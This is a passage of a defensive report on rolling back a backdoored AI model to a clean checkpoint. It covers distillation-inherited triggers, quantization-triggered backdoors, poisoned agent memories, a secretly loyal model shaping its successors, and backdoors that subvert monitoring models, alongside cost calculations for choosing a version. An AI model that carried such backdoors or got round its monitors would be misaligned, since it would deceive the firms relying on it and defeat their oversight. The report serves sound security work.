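2. Over the next 24 hours, look for similar cases and extend the protections to cover them.
3. Fix the source of the problem, for example by adjusting the model. This can take longer.

OpenAI roughly followed this pattern when it responded to the GPT-4o problem, changing the system prompt quickly before the slower work on training and tests. Its main remedy was restoring an earlier model, which Microsoft doesn't discuss.

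Microsoft also warns that investigators may narrow down the causes of an AI incident without tracing it to a single defect, and that the response shouldn't wait for them to find one. This is sensible advice for the first two stages, but the expenses firm can't choose a checkpoint for recovery without knowing at least roughly when the backdoor was introduced.

Microsoft recommends continued testing and monitoring under varied conditions after each stage, because a model may answer the same prompt differently on different days. Such testing should catch a fault like sycophancy, but is much less likely to catch a second backdoor whose trigger rarely appears.

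Banerjee and Aarne argue that nobody has yet produced a proper framework for protecting AI models against tampering, like the one the research organisation RAND published on preventing the theft of model weights. They want NIST to write voluntary standards covering a model's whole development. They also propose a centre, set up through the US Department of Homeland Security, where AI companies and national security agencies could share information about threats. If companies used it to report backdoors and failed recoveries, future guidance could draw on real cases.

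## When a rollback is a sound recovery step

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in 2025. The framework advises owners to keep a copy of the compromised weights as evidence, remove the poisoned data, roll back to a secure version and then try to reproduce the attack. Like the other guidance, it doesn't define a secure version.

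Restoring checkpoint k replaces the current weights with W_k and changes nothing else. It therefore removes the backdoor only if the attacker never influenced W_k, the restored file actually contains W_k, and nothing outside the file reintroduces the backdoor. Even without the backdoor, an old version may be unfit for use for unrelated reasons.

### Going back far enough

The checkpoint has to predate the earliest plausible compromise. An owner who goes by the date of discovery will tend to choose the newest version that seems fine, and will restore the backdoor if the attack happened before that version was saved. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026), a review of how factories recover from ransomware, calls this kind of mistake "backup over-trust". It recommends choosing a backup based on evidence that it is clean, not only on how recent it is.

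*Ancora* (2025) describes a recovery system for web applications that first finds the earliest malicious operation, then restores the latest clean database backup from before it and repeats only the legitimate operations that followed. A model owner can do much the same by restoring a checkpoint and repeating the legitimate training. But a database log lists every operation with its time, while the owner of a backdoored model may know only a range of dates when the backdoor could have been added. Almost no date can be ruled out completely, so the owner has to decide how much risk to accept that the restored checkpoint is backdoored too.

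After a hidden hardware error, supercomputer engineers can sometimes find a good version by trial and error. *Soft Errors Detection and Automatic Recovery based on Replication* (2020) describes a system that keeps a chain of checkpoints and tries an older one if the same error reappears after a restart. This is risky with a backdoor, because a checkpoint that handles the expenses firm's one known claim correctly may still contain the backdoor.

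The owner may also have deleted every clean version by the time anyone notices the problem. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, put a limit on this risk. If the owner keeps the last k checkpoints, saved at intervals of T, and errors take an average time μ to discover, then

P(no clean checkpoint left) ≤ e^(−(k − 1)T/μ)

This form assumes that discovery times follow an exponential distribution. With eight weekly checkpoints and an average delay of 20 weeks, the limit is 70%. Bringing it down to 5% takes 61 weekly checkpoints. Only the total time they span matters, so 13 checkpoints saved five weeks apart would do equally well, although a rollback would then lose more work. (The 20 weeks is just an example, since nobody knows how long backdoors usually go unnoticed.)

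Aupy and colleagues also suggest checking for errors just before saving a checkpoint, which guarantees that the last verified checkpoint is good. This guarantee holds only if the check catches every error, and no such check exists for backdoors.

### A genuine file with a clean history

A checkpoint that predates the backdoor is no use if someone has altered the file since. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well backups survive an attacker who controls an AI agent. When the agent's user account could write to the backups, the attacker destroyed them. Backups outside the agent's control survived, and they restored the files exactly after all eight attacks tested. The study covered memory, instruction and configuration files, but checkpoints need the same protection, so an account that trains or runs the model shouldn't be able to overwrite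 old versions.

Even a genuine checkpoint may have inherited a backdoor from its base model, its training data or a teacher model. The risk from a teacher depends heavily on what the student learned from. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, then trained students without any backdoor examples. Students that learned from the teachers' written answers to ordinary prompts refused at most 3% of triggered requests. Students that learned from the teachers' next-token probabilities on the same prompts refused between 19% and 85.5%.

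Those figures are for the most successful of four triggers, a combination of common words. The design came from *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), which found that ordinary backdoors don't reliably pass to a student but specially built ones do. Written answers look safer than probabilities, but Dubiński and colleagues still passed on a weak backdoor through text alone, using millions of number sequences. A provenance record should therefore note which kind of output each student learned from.

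### Closing the way in before retraining

After a rollback, the owner usually wants to repeat the legitimate training. If the attacker's data or access is still in place, retraining may rebuild the backdoored model.

Removing a bad teacher model may not be enough. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 3,000 examples, 150 of which paired a triggered request with a refusal. Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from those 150 examples without any teacher, and refused 87% to 93% of requests that ended with the trigger. A smaller Qwen student learned it only with a teacher. An owner who removed the teacher but kept the old prompts and answers could easily reintroduce the backdoor by training on them again.

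A backdoor may also get in through a stolen password, altered training code or the compromised model itself. One of Forethought's main worries is that a secretly loyal model could help build its successors and give them the same loyalty. Current models may not be capable of this, but guarding against it takes little effort. A model under suspicion shouldn't write, filter or score the training data for its replacement, or have access to the training code.

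### What a rollback leaves untouched

Restoring the base model doesn't change an adapter stored in another file, and testing the adapter with the restored base may not show whether it is safe. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a genuine base model and built adapters that responded to the small rounding errors introduced when an owner quantizes it. The adapters gave correct answers with the original base, but with a quantized copy they made the attacker's chosen mistake on one class of requests, such as labelling unsafe content as safe.

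Li and colleagues recommend running the same inputs through the model before and after quantization to look for new mistakes. The owner should repeat this check whenever the quantization settings change.

After a rollback, the owner has to replace old quantized (compressed) copies of the model and test the new ones separately, even if the restored model passed its own tests. Quantization rounds many different weights to the same number. If a copy stores weights to the nearest 0.1, for example, 0.46 and 0.54 both become 0.5. An attacker can train a malicious model, then retrain it to behave well at full precision while keeping every weight within the range that rounds to its malicious value, so that quantizing the model brings back the malicious behavior.

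In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) backdoored models that translated military messages from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, the altered models showed no confusion between friendly and hostile forces. After quantization, they swapped the two in up to 85.02% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that the attack may have been easier because the messages were synthetic and repetitive. Its success also varied with the model and the quantization method, so testing one quantized build doesn't show that another is safe.

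A student distilled from the backdoored version in July is a separate model, and its backdoor may not work exactly like the teacher's. Sumit and colleagues found that Gemma teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in a request, but students trained with the trigger at the end responded only when it was there. In another Gemma experiment, the backdoor was less precise in students, which refused 26% of requests containing a string similar to the trigger, compared with 14% for teachers. The expenses firm could miss an inherited backdoor if it tested a student only with the original claim, so it should also move the supplier's name around and try other names.

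Many agents keep notes and instructions that they reread in later sessions. A backdoored agent could have written the attacker's instructions into these files, and a clean model might follow them after the rollback, so the owner needs to restore or reset the files separately from the model.

It is hard to tell which of an agent's memories are clean. One detector that Chen and colleagues tried caught all 55 attacks on an agent's files, but it also flagged 58 of 60 ordinary sessions. Another flagged only three ordinary sessions, but it could assess just 23 of the attacks and caught 15 of those. The study covered agents misled by something they had read, not agents with tampered weights, so clean memories could be even harder to identify when the model is backdoored. If the memories aren't worth much, wiping them is probably the best choice.

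Restoring an agent in the middle of a task can also make it repeat actions in the outside world. In experiments reported in *ACRFence* (2026), a coding agent restored to a point just before an irreversible action repeated the action in all ten trials, compared with none of ten trials without a restore. *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that a restored agent words its request slightly differently, so the outside service treats it as new. An expenses agent could pay the same claim twice this way, unless its record of completed payments survives the rollback. Few researchers have studied such problems, and only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* included any way to roll back.

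**Code and past decisions.** Banerjee imagines a 2028 in which AI writes roughly 95% of new code at leading American technology companies, and Chinese intelligence officers see an opportunity. Even today, insecure code from a backdoored model would stay in a company's products after the company restored an earlier version of the model. Someone would have to identify the code the backdoored version wrote and review it, preferably without relying on tests that the same version wrote. The expenses firm has a smaller version of this task, because a rollback doesn't reverse payments on claims it wrongly approved.

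### Old faults that come back

A checkpoint can meet every condition so far and still be a poor model to use. The firm's February version was not trained on the staff corrections from June, so it will make the mistakes those corrections fixed. An older chatbot might leak personal data or be vulnerable to a jailbreak that its developer has since dealt with.

Attackers sometimes exploit this. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) distinguishes the usual question in rollback research, whether a system can return to a consistent state, from whether someone has restored an authentic but outdated version. Permissions can also be out of date. If the firm restored an agent's old settings along with its weights, the agent might regain access to an account the firm had closed to it in May.

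The firm should therefore run its current release tests on the February model, not the ones it used in February. A version that fails may still be a good starting point for retraining, as long as nobody deploys it before it is retrained.

### A choice among versions 7, 5 and 2

These conditions often pull in different directions, because an older version is less likely to contain the backdoor but needs more retraining. Suppose a company has to choose between versions 7, 5 and 2 of a model, each built from the ones before. From its logs, it estimates a 30% chance that version 7 contains the backdoor, 10% for version 5 and 2% for version 2. Retraining would cost 1, 3 or 8 units respectively, and restoring a poisoned version would cost 50, including the damage done before anyone notices and the cost of a second recovery. A unit might be $10,000. Then

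expected cost = retraining cost + P(poisoned) × 50

Version 7 needs the least retraining, but its expected cost is 1 + 0.30 × 50 = 16. The expected cost is 8 for version 5 and 9 for version 2, so version 5 is slightly better.

Now suppose the company scans a version before restoring it. The scanner catches 70% of poisoned models (its sensitivity, s) and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones (f). If p was the chance of poison before the scan, the chance after a pass is

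P(poisoned | passed) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Out of 1,000 cases like version 5, 100 would be poisoned, and 30 of those would pass. Of the 900 clean ones, 882 would pass. So if version 5 passes, the chance that it is poisoned is 30 out of 912, or about 3.3%.

| Version | Chance of poison | Retraining cost | Expected cost | Chance after passing its scan | Expected cost after passing |
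|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.30 | 1 | 16 | 0.116 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 3 | 8 | 0.033 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 8 | 9 | 0.006 | 8.3 |

Version 5 is still the best choice, now by a wider margin. Before the scan, raising its estimated chance of being poisoned from 10% to just over 12% would have made version 2 the better choice. After a pass, the original estimate would have to be about 28% for version 2 to be better. The wider margin helps because these estimates are usually the least certain part of the calculation.

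The choice also depends on how much harm a second failure would do. Without a scan, version 7 is the best choice if restoring a poisoned version would do less than 10 units of harm, version 5 if it would do between 10 and 62.5, and version 2 if it would do more. After a passed scan, the thresholds rise to about 24 and 187. A company whose model drafts newsletters might reasonably restore version 7, while one whose model controls payments might go back to version 2.

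A better scanner makes newer versions more attractive. If it caught more than about 87% of backdoors like this one, version 7 would have the lowest expected loss after passing the scan. If it caught only 20%, the expected losses after a pass would be 14.0, 7.2 and 8.8, hardly better than with no scan. If the backdoor were a cryptographic one that no feasible test of the model's answers can reveal, passing such a test would leave the expected losses the same as with no test.

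If version 5 fails its scan, the chance that it is poisoned rises to about 80%. Version 7 is even more likely to be poisoned, because it was built from version 5. The chance for version 2 also rises, from 2% to about 16%, since an attack that reached version 5 might have happened before version 2. Version 2's expected loss rises to about 16, still far below the 43 or so for either of the others.

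If a scanner passed all three versions, that would not be three times as much evidence as passing one, because a scanner that misses a backdoor in version 5 will probably miss the same backdoor in version 7. The calculation also treats a 1% chance of losing 50 units as equal to a certain loss of 0.5, and a company that couldn't survive the larger loss should lean towards the older version.

### Rollback compared with the alternatives

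Each of the main remedies is the best one in some situation:

| Remedy | Best case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Good records date the attack, and a genuine earlier version exists | The attack may be older than it looks |
| Repair in place | The owner knows the bad behaviour, and no clean version is available or there is no time to retrain | Hidden or additional backdoors may survive |
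| Retraining from scratch | Training is cheap, and the owner can replace any doubtful data | Poison left in the data comes back |
| Changing supplier | The fault is in the base model, and the firm's own data is clean | The new model may share an ancestor, a teacher or data with the old one |

A rollback is usually the strongest option for a firm that fine-tunes a trusted base model in separate stages. It removes every change the attacker made to the model after the chosen checkpoint, including backdoors the firm hasn't discovered. A repair usually targets a particular behaviour and may leave others in place.

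Repairs are more attractive for adapters, because the base model can stay as it is. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) describes a method that changes the direction of a poisoned adapter's weights, layer by layer, to realign them with the trusted base. The method reduced the effect of five kinds of backdoor in three models, and each patch took less than 20 seconds to build. That could be valuable on the first day of an incident. Detaching the adapter is safer if the firm can manage without it for a while.

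Retraining from scratch is like choosing a version 0 in the calculation above. Suppose it costs 30 units and certainly removes the poison. Before any scan, it is a better choice than version 2 only if restoring a poisoned version would cost more than 1,100 units. For a small adapter, though, retraining may cost little more than a rollback, in which case there is little reason to trust an intermediate version.

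For the expenses firm, "from scratch" would mean repeating its fine-tuning from the January base model, which doesn't help if that base is poisoned. In that case the firm would do better to switch to another supplier's base model and fine-tune it on the firm's own records. It should first check that the new model wasn't made by fine-tuning the old one, since such a model would be no improvement. The firm's old adapters probably won't fit the new model.

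The firm can also combine these remedies, for example by running the February model while it prepares a retrained one.

### When no checkpoint can be trusted

Every saved version is suspect when the base model was poisoned or the attacker had access to the storage before the records begin. Aupy and colleagues call the equivalent in supercomputing an irrecoverable failure, and the only remedy is to restart the computation from the beginning.

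For the expenses firm, starting again means using a different base model, its own original records and new training machines. The records need checking too, because they include decisions the backdoored model made. Training on that model's wrong approvals could teach a clean model to favour the same supplier.

A firm that can't replace the model immediately can still limit what a backdoor could do. It could let the model sort claims while people make every decision, or it could require two models from unrelated suppliers to approve each claim before paying it, so that a backdoor in one model couldn't get a claim paid by itself. The protection from using two models would be much weaker if both had learned from the same teacher model or the same poisoned web pages. Disagreements between the models would also cause more delays.

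Restoring the least suspicious checkpoint may still be a sensible stopgap. But the firm should tell anyone who relies on the model that it is a stopgap, and shouldn't build future versions on that checkpoint.

### When the auditing tools may be compromised

Investigators increasingly use AI to search training data, read logs and examine weights. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target these tools too, and suggests running them in isolated environments. Forethought describes a worse possibility, in which an attacker uses a secret password to remove a model's safeguards and take over the monitoring models that might have reported the attack. If a company builds its monitors from the same base model as the suspect model, one backdoor could affect both.

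This lowers the value of a passed scan. Suppose that half of the attackers able to poison the company's model could also make its scanner ignore the backdoor. The scanner's actual sensitivity would then be 35% instead of 70%. After passing, versions 7, 5 and 2 would have expected costs of about 12.1, 6.4 and 8.7. Version 5 would still be the best choice, but version 7 would lose most of the benefit of passing the scan.

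A second tool from an unrelated developer would be better than running the same scanner again, which would fail in the same way. Simple checks that don't involve a language model would also be better, such as computing the checkpoint's hash on a clean machine. The company can also plant a harmless backdoor in a test model and see whether the auditor finds it. Missing it would show that the auditor is unreliable, but finding it would be less conclusive, because a compromised auditor might catch every backdoor except the attacker's.
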